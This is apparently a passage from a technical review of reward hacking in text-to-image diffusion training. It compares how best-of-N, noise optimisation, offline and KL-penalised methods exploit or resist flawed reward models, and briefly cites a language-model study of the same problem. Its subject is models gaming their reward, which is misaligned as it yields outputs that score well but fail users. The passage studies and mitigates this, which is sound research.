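Smoothing improved every score, including the one that training maximised, so its benefit didn't come simply from optimising the reward less. But the scores showed little hacking even without smoothing. PickScore fell by only 0.06 with DRaFT-LV and 0.04 with AlignProp, and it rose with the other two methods, which also raised HPS much further. So four methods that follow the gradient of the same reward model had different side effects.

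The paper also reports that sharper rewards went with lower PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67) during a DRaFT run. These correlations are weaker evidence than the effect of smoothing, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. In a small study, 17 annotators preferred the look of the smoothed versions of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 in 57–65% of comparisons.

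Smoothing over images changes the reward by giving each image a new score that any algorithm could use, while smoothing over weights changes how the algorithm trains the generator on a score. The paper reports that each helped on its own and that they worked best together, so the results don't settle whether the reward or the algorithm was at fault.

Neither kind of smoothing adds information about what people like to the reward model. Smoothing flattens narrow peaks in the reward, and a score that rises gradually as the whole picture becomes more saturated has no such peak. Smoothing should therefore remove noise-like exploits more easily than a general bias towards vivid colour, though the paper doesn't test the two separately.

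### Keeping the best of N images

Best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ images, needs no training and applies limited optimisation pressure. The chosen image must be one of the $N$ that the untuned generator made, so no image can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under that generator.

The KL divergence is limited too. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's images that score lower than a given image. For a random image, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ images must all score lower. If there are no ties, the divergence is

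$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$ the formula gives $2.773 - 0.938$, or about 1.84. Ties can only lower the true value, so the formula is an upper bound. With 1,000 images the bound is still only 5.91.

The three-image example from the theory section shows why it matters how the reward is optimised. Choosing the best of 16 images returns an exploit only if the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%.

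| Method | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.42 |
| Exponential tilting, λ = 3 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.90 | 4.56 |

The first two rows have almost the same proxy reward and divergence, but choosing the best of 16 gives twice the true quality. Best-of-16 makes exploits about 16 times as common, while tilting makes them 122 times as common. A large enough $N$ still causes hacking. In this example, true quality peaks at about $N=34$ and falls below its starting value at about $N=360$.

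The example favours best-of-$N$, because its exploits are very rare. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### Steering an image as it forms

Best-of-$N$ is slow when high-scoring images are rare, so other methods search more actively, still without changing the generator's weights. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) adjusts the noise used to make a single image by following the reward's gradient. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found clear reward hacking with this method. When the prompt asked for a fly and the reward was Aesthetic Score, DNO produced a high-scoring picture without one. With a reward for darkness, it turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black. When the reward was a common preference score, images became oversaturated and lost detail over 50 rounds of optimisation.

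DNO exploits the reward without groups of images, clipping or weight updates, so none of these is necessary for hacking. Its results also count against an explanation from Yan and colleagues, who attribute hacking in diffusion training to using a single reward for every denoising step. DNO computes a separate gradient for the noise at each step, yet hacking still occurs.

MIRA, the proposed repair, adds a penalty meant to keep the finished image close to what the generator would normally make:

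$$\beta\,\big(S(z_0) - S(z)\big), \qquad S(z) = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\lVert s(x_t \mid z)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ is the optimised noise, and $s$ is the direction in which the generator would move a noisy image to make it more probable. Zhai and colleagues describe the difference as an upper bound on the KL divergence. This bound can't hold in general, because swapping $z$ and $z_0$ reverses the sign of the difference, and a KL divergence is never negative.

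MIRA can still be useful without that guarantee. Its images were closer to the untuned generator's than DNO's were on CMMD, a separate measure of distance (0.063 against 0.281). In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Aesthetic Score as the reward, but in only 56% on SDXL with HPSv2. MIRA's images had lower Aesthetic Scores than DNO's, so some of the benefit may have come from weaker optimisation.

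Best-of-$N$ also seemed less prone to hacking than DNO. With GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA beat DNO in 80% of comparisons on simple animal prompts and beat the best of 50 images in 62%. This is consistent with a limit on how hard best-of-$N$ can optimise the reward, although the study didn't compare DNO and best-of-50 directly.

Other work on steering also warns of reward hacking. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that searching over pixels, or over the generator's compressed version of them, can satisfy a reward with meaningless noise. *RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) steers with several rewards at once but still penalises departures from the original image, because strong guidance can distort the image's layout or cause reward hacking.

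*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) presents a different approach, DAS, which denoises several candidates in parallel, steers them with the reward's gradient, copies promising ones and drops others. With enough candidates, the images follow the exponentially tilted distribution, which is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

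DAS relies on tempering, which gives the reward little weight early in denoising and full weight at the end. Early predictions of the finished image are unreliable, so their scores are too. Without tempering, DAS over-optimised Aesthetic Score and ended with low ImageReward, even with 32 candidates. With tempering, four or eight candidates were enough to score well on both. The reward and the final target were the same in both versions, so the over-optimisation came from how the algorithm approached the target.

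Kim and colleagues also compared DAS with SEIKO, a method that fine-tunes the generator using reward gradients and a KL penalty. Each method was limited to 1,024 Aesthetic Scores, from which it built its own model of the reward. SEIKO's images had a slightly higher Aesthetic Score than those from DAS (6.88 against 6.77) but a much lower ImageReward (−0.31 against 1.25). They also differed less from one another, with a perceptual distance of 0.51 against 0.66.

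Kim and colleagues attribute the narrowness of fine-tuned generators to mode-seeking. The tilted distribution may contain several groups of good images. Training with a KL penalty penalises a generator heavily for making images outside those groups, but much less for leaving out a group. A generator that can't fit all the groups may therefore produce images from only one. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* gives the same explanation and adds brittle reward gradients as a second cause.

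Whether DAS avoids over-optimisation, as the paper's title claims, depends on how heavily the reward is weighted. In the three-image example, even perfect sampling from the tilted distribution returns exploits 58% of the time at $\lambda = 5$. DAS can avoid the damage caused by sampling that distribution poorly, but it can't remove the exploits the distribution contains.

### Learning from images made in advance

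Offline methods train on a fixed collection of images, so the reward model never has to score the unusual pictures that training produces. Diffusion-DPO, a method presented in 2024, learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images. It has no separate reward model and instead uses an implicit reward:

$$s_\theta(x) = -\beta\Big(\lVert v - v_\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert v - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2\Big)$$

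Here $v$ is the correct velocity for a noisy copy of the image, and $v_\theta$ and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the predictions of the new and reference models. An image has a high implicit reward if the new model denoises it more accurately than the reference model. Training raises this reward for preferred images relative to rejected ones.

*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups of images with explicit scores. Before training starts, the untuned generator makes 16 images for each prompt. The method turns each group's scores into target probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is an image's score and $\tau = 0.05$, and trains the implicit rewards to match them. In a group of just two images with lettering scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the targets would be 88% and 12%. If the scores differed by only 0.001, the targets would be almost equal, so GDRO doesn't magnify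 tiny differences the way GRPO does.

An exploit can enter the training data only if the untuned generator already produces it. At the rate in the three-image example, a pool of 16 images would contain an exploit for 1.6% of prompts. The drawback, which Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is a lack of exploration. If none of the 16 images shows the right number of giraffes, the method has no correct example to learn from.

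One study trained FLUX.1-dev to render text with GDRO and Flow-GRPO, then asked 21 people to choose the best of four images from different generators. Some votes were ties.

| Generator | Automatic lettering score | Votes for best quality | Votes for best match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 33.1% | 26.7% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 17.9% | 16.9% |
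| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 8.1% | 9.5% |

At the same lettering score, GDRO preserved image quality much better. The two Flow-GRPO rows are also evidence about timing, because they provide a rare human comparison of different points in one run. Between steps 160 and 400, the automatic score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, but people mostly saw no difference in text accuracy (83% of votes on this were ties), and the images lost quality. The study used only 20 sets of images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

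Offline training didn't eliminate hacking. With a weaker penalty, GDRO's lettering score approached 0.85 by about step 100, but a combined measure of lettering and image quality fell quickly. On GenEval, at an accuracy of 0.85, GDRO's UnifiedReward ratings for coherence and style fell 50–60% as much as Flow-GRPO's. The generator can still drift towards images unlike those in the fixed training set, because training changes how it denoises all images.

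Training on pairs alone was less stable. When Wang, Chen and colleagues ran DPO within their framework, training collapsed at around step 300 on lettering and step 200 on GenEval. A ranking loss can fall while the best image becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the others falls faster. GDRO counters this by adding the ordinary training loss on the best image in each group.

Human ratings in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* also placed reward-weighted training above DRaFT and ReFL, even though it raised ImageReward much less. This simple offline method gives more weight to high-scoring images from the original generator.

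### The same reward under different methods

Some rewards produce similar artefacts under different optimisation methods. HPS made images more colourful under both DRaFT and GRPO. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows that SDXL, trained using DRaFT with PickScore as the reward, drew an astronaut on a unicorn with nearly the same pose and background from six different seeds. Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty similarly reduced variety. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains an extra network to predict rewards during denoising, reports simplified scenes and missing backgrounds when GenEval is the only reward. Flow-GRPO produced almost flat drawings with that reward.

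| Reward | Similar damage | Where the result differed |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Strong colours with GRPO, DRaFT and DNO | PickScore fell with AlignProp but rose with ReFL |
| PickScore | Loss of variety with Flow-GRPO and DRaFT | DAS kept more variety |
| Aesthetic Score | Loss of variety with DDPO and AlignProp | DNO could lose the subject of the prompt |
| ImageReward | High-frequency noise with DRaFT and ReFL | The policy gradient gave cleaner images |
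| GenEval | Missing detail with Flow-GRPO and critic-based training | GDRO kept more detail |
| Lettering | Oversized text with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO | DPO sometimes turned the text into a watermark |
| Small file size | Plain images with DRaFT, nearly blank ones with DNO | MIRA's version for such rewards kept the subject |

Large, visible changes such as stronger colour or bigger text recur most often. One would expect this if many algorithms can find a reward model's broad biases, while fine noise is easier to find with the reward model's gradient. The pattern supports the claim that the flaw comes from the reward model. But Yan and colleagues also found that the damage can differ at nearly the same proxy reward, so the algorithm matters too.

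None of these studies compared gradient, generation-time and offline methods at equal distance from the reference model. The GDRO comparison used equal lettering scores, and some of MIRA's used equal computing time. GDRO may therefore do less damage than Flow-GRPO either because it moves the generator less to reach the same score or because it moves the generator in a better direction.

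## Experiments that limit how far the generator may move

Developers can also keep a flawed reward and limit how far training moves the generator from its reference model. The limit might protect image quality only because the generator earns less reward, in which case a shorter training run would work as well. But if the generator earns as much reward as an unrestricted one and keeps its image quality, then the loss of quality was avoidable even with the flawed reward.

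### What a KL penalty costs

Liu and colleagues tested this directly with Flow-GRPO by training SD3.5-M on three rewards, with and without a KL penalty. They set the penalty's strength β to 0.04 for GenEval and lettering and 0.01 for PickScore. The last three columns show scores on DrawBench's general prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
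|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

With the two rule-based rewards, the penalty removed almost all the measured damage and lowered accuracy by at most one point. DeQA is a weak check because it did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' flawed images, but the other two scorers gave similar results here.

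Exponential tilting explains why image quality fell so little under the penalty, because it preserves the odds between images with equal scores. Suppose the untuned generator draws four giraffes well nine times out of ten when it gets the number right. Good and bad drawings of four giraffes get the same counting score, so the ideal penalised generator still draws them well nine times out of ten, even as it draws the wrong number less often. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves that ratio, and the drawings can get worse without lowering the reward.

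A learned preference model rarely gives two images exactly the same score. If it rates an oversaturated picture above a natural one, a generator that still often produces the natural one earns less reward than it could. In the PickScore runs, the gain in PickScore was about 6% smaller with the penalty, but the generator kept its variety.

Liu and colleagues also report that the penalised runs needed longer to reach the same reward, and they conclude from their learning curves that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Gao and colleagues had found that the two had the same effect in language models. The difference may come from the kind of reward. Gao and colleagues optimised a learned score meant to measure overall quality, whereas GenEval does not measure most of what makes a picture good. The unpenalised generator may also have made better pictures when it first reached 95%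 than at the end of its run.

Two other studies found a similar benefit. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) trained a discrete flow model, which builds its output from tokens instead of continuous values, on GenEval. A penalty with β = 0.01 reduced hacking and significantly improved most of the other scores on DrawBench. Ping and colleagues trained on several rewards at once, and a much smaller penalty, with β = 0.001, reduced hacking of the secondary rewards early in training. The final GenEval2 score was higher than without a penalty, and no other reward ended lower. The penalty probably helped by keeping the easiest rewards from dominating the first updates, which is roughly Ping and colleagues' explanation.

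However, a fixed penalty sometimes delays the late decline without preventing it. He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that updates the predicted velocity without calculating likelihoods. Without a penalty, GenEval accuracy reached 0.94 by step 400, and HPSv3 fell from the untuned generator's 9.70 to 5.66. With β = 0.04, accuracy was only 0.72 at step 400, but HPSv3 rose to 11.51. By step 1,200, accuracy reached 0.90 and HPSv3 fell back to 10.04. PickScore rose from 22.40 to 22.54, then fell below its starting value to 21.96.

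Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that hacking still occurred for some prompts in their penalised runs. The same β applies to every prompt, although hacking begins after much less optimisation on some prompts than on others.

### Choosing the penalty and the reference

Developers have to choose β before training, and a wrong choice wastes the run. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 50 for each combination of generator and reward model. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so trying all eight values took 256 GPU hours. The best values differed so much between generators that a developer can't simply reuse one that worked for another generator.

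The effect of a drift penalty also depends on the reference model. Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on each prediction, and their images are much worse without it. A penalty measured from the unguided model would pull the generator towards poorer images, so *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* measures drift from the original model with guidance switched on. The method also sets each image's penalty according to its reward.

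*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another variant, ORW-CFM-W2, which replaces the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into another. For a flow model with a deterministic sampler, the KL divergence takes a lot of computation because it requires an integral along the whole path from noise to image. According to the survey, some such penalty is essential when a generator learns from its own latest images, because each round of training then starts from what the last one produced.

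Another variant, ADRPO, varies the penalty's strength with each image's advantage. This could be risky with a flawed reward. An exploit has a high advantage because the reward model overrates it, so a rule that relaxes the penalty for high-advantage images would also relax it for exploits.

### Stopping early

Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple (2025) used early stopping on a complete text-to-image system in *DiT-Air*. They trained the generator on 1.5 billion image-text pairs, fine-tuned it on 1,033 carefully chosen pairs, and then trained it against HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT. For this last stage, they picked the 2,000 prompts on which the generator scored worst and passed the reward's gradient through half of the 50 denoising steps.

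HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, so the researchers stopped reward training early, after 4,800 steps with 64 images per step.

| Stage of training | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic Score | FID (lower is closer to real images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 512 pixels | 74.2 | 20.7 | 5.62 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen pairs | 79.0 | 21.5 | 5.89 | 22.5 |
| Reward training, stopped early | 82.9 | 22.1 | 6.21 | 32.2 |

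Every score that training did not target improved except FID, which rose. The rise doesn't necessarily mean worse pictures, because the middle stage, which used no reward model, raised FID by almost as much. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the shift towards a narrower style, and they report fewer structural defects after reward training.

The result shows that a developer can gain a good deal from HPSv2 before its faults start to dominate. It doesn't show how much stopping early helped, because the paper doesn't report a longer run for comparison. The paper also doesn't say which measurement the researchers used to decide when to stop. Early stopping is difficult in practice because the training reward keeps rising, so the developer needs another measure to detect the damage.

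### GARDO's three restraints

GARDO, published by He and colleagues in December 2025, is meant to keep the safety of a KL penalty without the slow training. Penalising every image also holds back those that deserve their high scores, so GARDO penalises only images whose proxy reward looks suspiciously high.

To find them, it compares the training reward $\tilde R$ with two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, written $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$. These have different scales, so the method converts each score to a win rate $w$, as Pref-GRPO does, but within the whole batch:

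$$U(x) = w\big(\tilde R(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(\hat R_1(x)\big) + w\big(\hat R_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose an image beats 90% of the others on lettering but only 30% on Aesthetic Score and 20% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score $U$ is 0.90 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.20, or 0.65. An image with the same lettering score that beats 80% of the others on both scorers gets only 0.10. At the start of training, the KL penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest $U$. This share grows by a tenth of its value when the batch's average $U$ exceeds every average from the last 20 rounds and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below all of them. In practice, the share stayed around 10%.

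The second restraint concerns the reference model. A fixed reference becomes outdated as the generator improves, so the penalty increasingly hinders useful changes. GARDO replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL term exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 training steps at the latest.

The third favours varied images. DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, turns each image into a list of features, and $d$ is the cosine distance between an image's features and those of the most similar image in the group. GARDO multiplies an image's advantage by $d$ if the advantage is positive. Two images with an advantage of 1.2 and distances of 0.05 and 0.20 would then have advantages of 0.06 and 0.24, so the more distinctive one has four times the influence. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the generator isn't rewarded for strange but bad images.

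He and colleagues describe this step as amplifying the advantages of varied images. As written, though, the formula shrinks nearly all positive advantages. The untuned generator's average distance between two images for a prompt is about 0.22, if the paper's diversity scores are percentages, and the nearest image is closer still. With the change, training therefore also relies less on copying good images and more on avoiding bad ones, which might account for some of the benefit.

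### What GARDO achieved

The table gives results for SD3.5-M after 600 training steps on lettering and, in separate runs, 2,000 steps on GenEval. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Method | Lettering accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
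| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| The same, with β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 | – | – | – |

On text rendering, GARDO came within a point of plain GRPO's accuracy and kept HPSv3 at the untuned model's level. On GenEval, it matched plain GRPO's score exactly and avoided about 86% of the fall in HPSv3 that plain GRPO caused. Because the two methods scored so similarly on both tasks, weaker optimisation of the reward can't explain the difference in HPSv3.

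Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO's advantages recovered only 6% of the lost HPSv3 score on GenEval. GARDO avoids most of the loss even though its pseudocode keeps the division. The division therefore accounts for a small part of the problem with these two rewards.

The ordinary penalty of 0.01 produced the highest HPSv3 score in both tasks, but much lower accuracy after the same number of steps. Flow-GRPO's results suggest that longer training would close most of the accuracy gap. GARDO mainly saves time, and a developer who can train for longer might do as well with the ordinary penalty.

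In another test, the researchers trained the generator on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked it for ten or eleven. The untuned generator got these larger counts right 1% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on 1–9 objects | Accuracy on 10 objects | Accuracy on 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
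| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty limited the generator's learning of a new skill as well as any hacking. With the weaker penalty, the generator scored 21 points lower on the trained counts but almost the same on new counts, so some of what the penalty prevented was probably overfitting to the training prompts.

The strict reward-ceiling view does not easily explain these results, because the lettering reward had the same flaws in every run, yet HPSv3 ended anywhere between 8.11 and 9.89. But GARDO changes more than the algorithm, since its gate relies on two additional reward models. Late in training, most images in a batch have perfect lettering, so their win rates on that reward are equal. The images with the highest $U$ are then those that Aesthetic Score and ImageReward rank lowest. In effect, the gate adds information about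 image quality that the lettering reward lacks.

He and colleagues compared the gate with simply mixing the scorers into the reward, with 80% of the weight on lettering and 10% on each of the others. The lettering score rose much more slowly with the mixture. They report only that score, so the comparison doesn't show which approach preserved image quality better.

Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are also listed as unseen metrics in GARDO's evaluation, but its gate uses both, so HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer checks. On PickScore, GARDO scored about the same as the untuned generator after training on lettering (22.41 against 22.40) and slightly lower after training on GenEval (22.34). The paper has no human ratings, and adding them would be the most useful improvement.

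Limiting the generator's movement should also work best with rewards like lettering and GenEval, which ignore most aspects of quality. The only evidence for a learned preference score comes from one experiment that trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2. In that experiment, GARDO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and scored better on other reward models, while the GRPO images contained unnecessary or unwanted detail. GARDO's gate depends on ImageReward disagreeing with the training reward, so it will miss any bias that ImageReward and HPSv2 share.

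GARDO also worked with DiffusionNFT, reaching a GenEval accuracy of 0.95 by step 400 with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. Diversity still dropped by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57.

### Resets and the late decline

Between steps 600 and 1,400, GARDO's lettering accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The fall in HPSv3 is small and, without repeated runs, might partly be chance. But PickScore and ImageReward also fell, and the theory of KL penalties gives a reason to expect a decline.

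With a fixed reference, the penalty limits the total optimisation pressure to $1/\beta$. After a reset, the next round of training starts from the result of the previous one, so the pressure adds up. If each round runs to its optimum, the generator after $m$ rounds is

$$p_m(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{m\,r(x)/\beta}$$

In the three-image example from the theory section, one round with β = 0.4 gives a pressure of 2.5 and the best possible mean quality, 0.41. A reset and a second round raise the pressure to 5 and lower mean quality to −0.77. Resets therefore turn a limit on how far the generator drifts in total into a limit on how fast it drifts. GARDO resets its reference at least 13 times before step 1,400, so it has to rely mainly on the gate to prevent exploits.

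Resetting the reference might still be better than using a single weak penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two in a language model. One run used a fixed reference and β = 0.06, and the other used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. Five rounds at 0.3 should give the same pressure as one at 0.06. At step 1,200, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward, which stands in for true quality. The formula doesn't predict this difference, so the path training takes must matter as well as its target.

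The advantage was less consistent when the researchers stopped each run early. On a standard set of instructions, the model trained with resets had a higher win rate than the one trained with a KL penalty for only one of three random seeds (42.4% against 38.5%), and a slightly lower win rate for the other two.

### Restraining some denoising steps

A KL penalty normally applies to every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful in image generation, because the early steps determine the composition and the late ones add detail. To preserve variety, the penalty should be strong early in denoising and weak towards the end.

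Their method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), works after training is over. At each denoising step it mixes the predictions of the original and tuned generators:

$$f_{\mathrm{AIG}}(x_t,t) = \gamma(t)\,f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,f_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The weight $\gamma$ on the original generator's prediction falls from 1 at the start, when the image is pure noise, to 0 at the end. If the original generator predicts −1.2 for some value and the tuned one predicts −0.8, the mixture starts at −1.2, reaches −1.0 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and ends at −0.8. The original generator therefore determines the pose and background, and the tuned one completes the image. The user can change the balance between them without retraining.

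LoRA scaling, an older method, is also applied after training. LoRA stores the changes from fine-tuning as a small set of extra weights, and scaling multiplies those changes by a number below 1. Jena and colleagues show that, close to the trained optimum, this is equivalent to a penalty on how far the weights have moved. Scaling affects all denoising steps equally, like an ordinary KL penalty.

They compared the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, trained with DRaFT using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity. LoRA scaling did almost as well on FID but covered less of the original generator's variety, especially with SDXL. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people judged AIG's images more varied and higher in quality than those from unrestrained DRaFT, and no worse at matching the prompt. Participants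 compared AIG only with DRaFT, so only automatic scores support its advantage over a KL penalty.

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the original generator for the first denoising steps and the tuned one for the rest. In training, ordinary ReFL produces each image from pure noise with the tuned generator. ImageReFL adds noise to a real photograph, has the generator remove the noise, and trains on the score of the result. The generator therefore learns to improve an image whose composition is already fixed. The ordinary denoising loss and an occasional step of standard ReFL limit overfitting.

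The table shows SDXL trained on HPSv2.1. Images took 40 denoising steps, and diversity is again the average distance between images for one prompt.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, tuned generator throughout | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 |
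| ReFL, tuned generator for the last 20 steps | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL, tuned generator for the last 5 steps | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 |

The first and third rows use the same tuned weights. Replacing the tuned generator with the original in the first half of denoising lowered the training reward but raised PickScore and improved the match with the prompt. Some of the extra reward in the first row therefore probably came from hacking, which could be undone without further training. However, classifier-free guidance may account for part of the change. The original generator used it and the tuned one did not, so only the mixed versions had guidance in the early steps, which would by itself improve the match with the prompt.

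Twenty people compared ImageReFL with ordinary ReFL in a study that collected 4,800 votes. ImageReFL won 69–77% of comparisons on diversity across the four combinations of two generators and two rewards. It also won 69–73% on attractiveness in three of those setups, but only 46% in the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1. Greater variety therefore didn't usually make the pictures less attractive.

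Sorokin and colleagues note that their approach needs two sets of weights in memory and that errors in the reward model can still cause artefacts. A restraint on the early steps can't do much about garish texture, which appears late in denoising. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan and colleagues therefore put their restraint at the other end. They reward the preference score only in the middle of denoising, and in the last stage they reward closeness to the original generator's output:

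$$r_{\mathrm{late}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat x_0 - x_0^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the finished image predicted from the current state, and $x_0^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original generator's image for the same prompt. In a run trained on PickScore, adding this term to the method's other two stages raised the CLIP score from 0.241 to 0.244 and the Aesthetic Score from 5.77 to 5.81. The run reached a PickScore of 22.2 in 6.6 hours instead of 6.8. The gains are small, but they came without a loss of reward. The two approaches are compatible, since one protects variety in composition and the other protects detail.

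### Primacy bias, an earlier explanation

Before researchers applied GRPO to image generators, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that over-optimisation comes partly from primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning systems to overfit their first experiences and adapt poorly to later ones.

Their method, TDPO, trains a critic alongside the generator. The critic is a small network that estimates a separate reward for each denoising step. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, make a network worse at learning, and had recommended resetting them. In their critic, however, Zhang and colleagues found that dormant neurons seemed to limit over-optimisation, while active ones seemed to reflect the primacy bias. An extended version, TDPO-R, therefore resets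 the active neurons at regular intervals. The researchers report that this improved scores on reward models not used in training.

TDPO did poorly in a later comparison by Yan and colleagues. At nearly equal Aesthetic Scores, its images had the largest Fréchet distance (101.4, against 95.2 for DDPO and 49.4 for their own method) and the lowest CLIP score. Their table lists TDPO without the resets, so the comparison tests the rewards for each denoising step more than the idea of primacy bias.

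GRPO is a more serious problem for the primacy-bias explanation, because it has no critic and generators trained with it still hack their rewards in the familiar way. Primacy bias in the critic may worsen over-optimisation in methods that have one, but it can't be the general cause.
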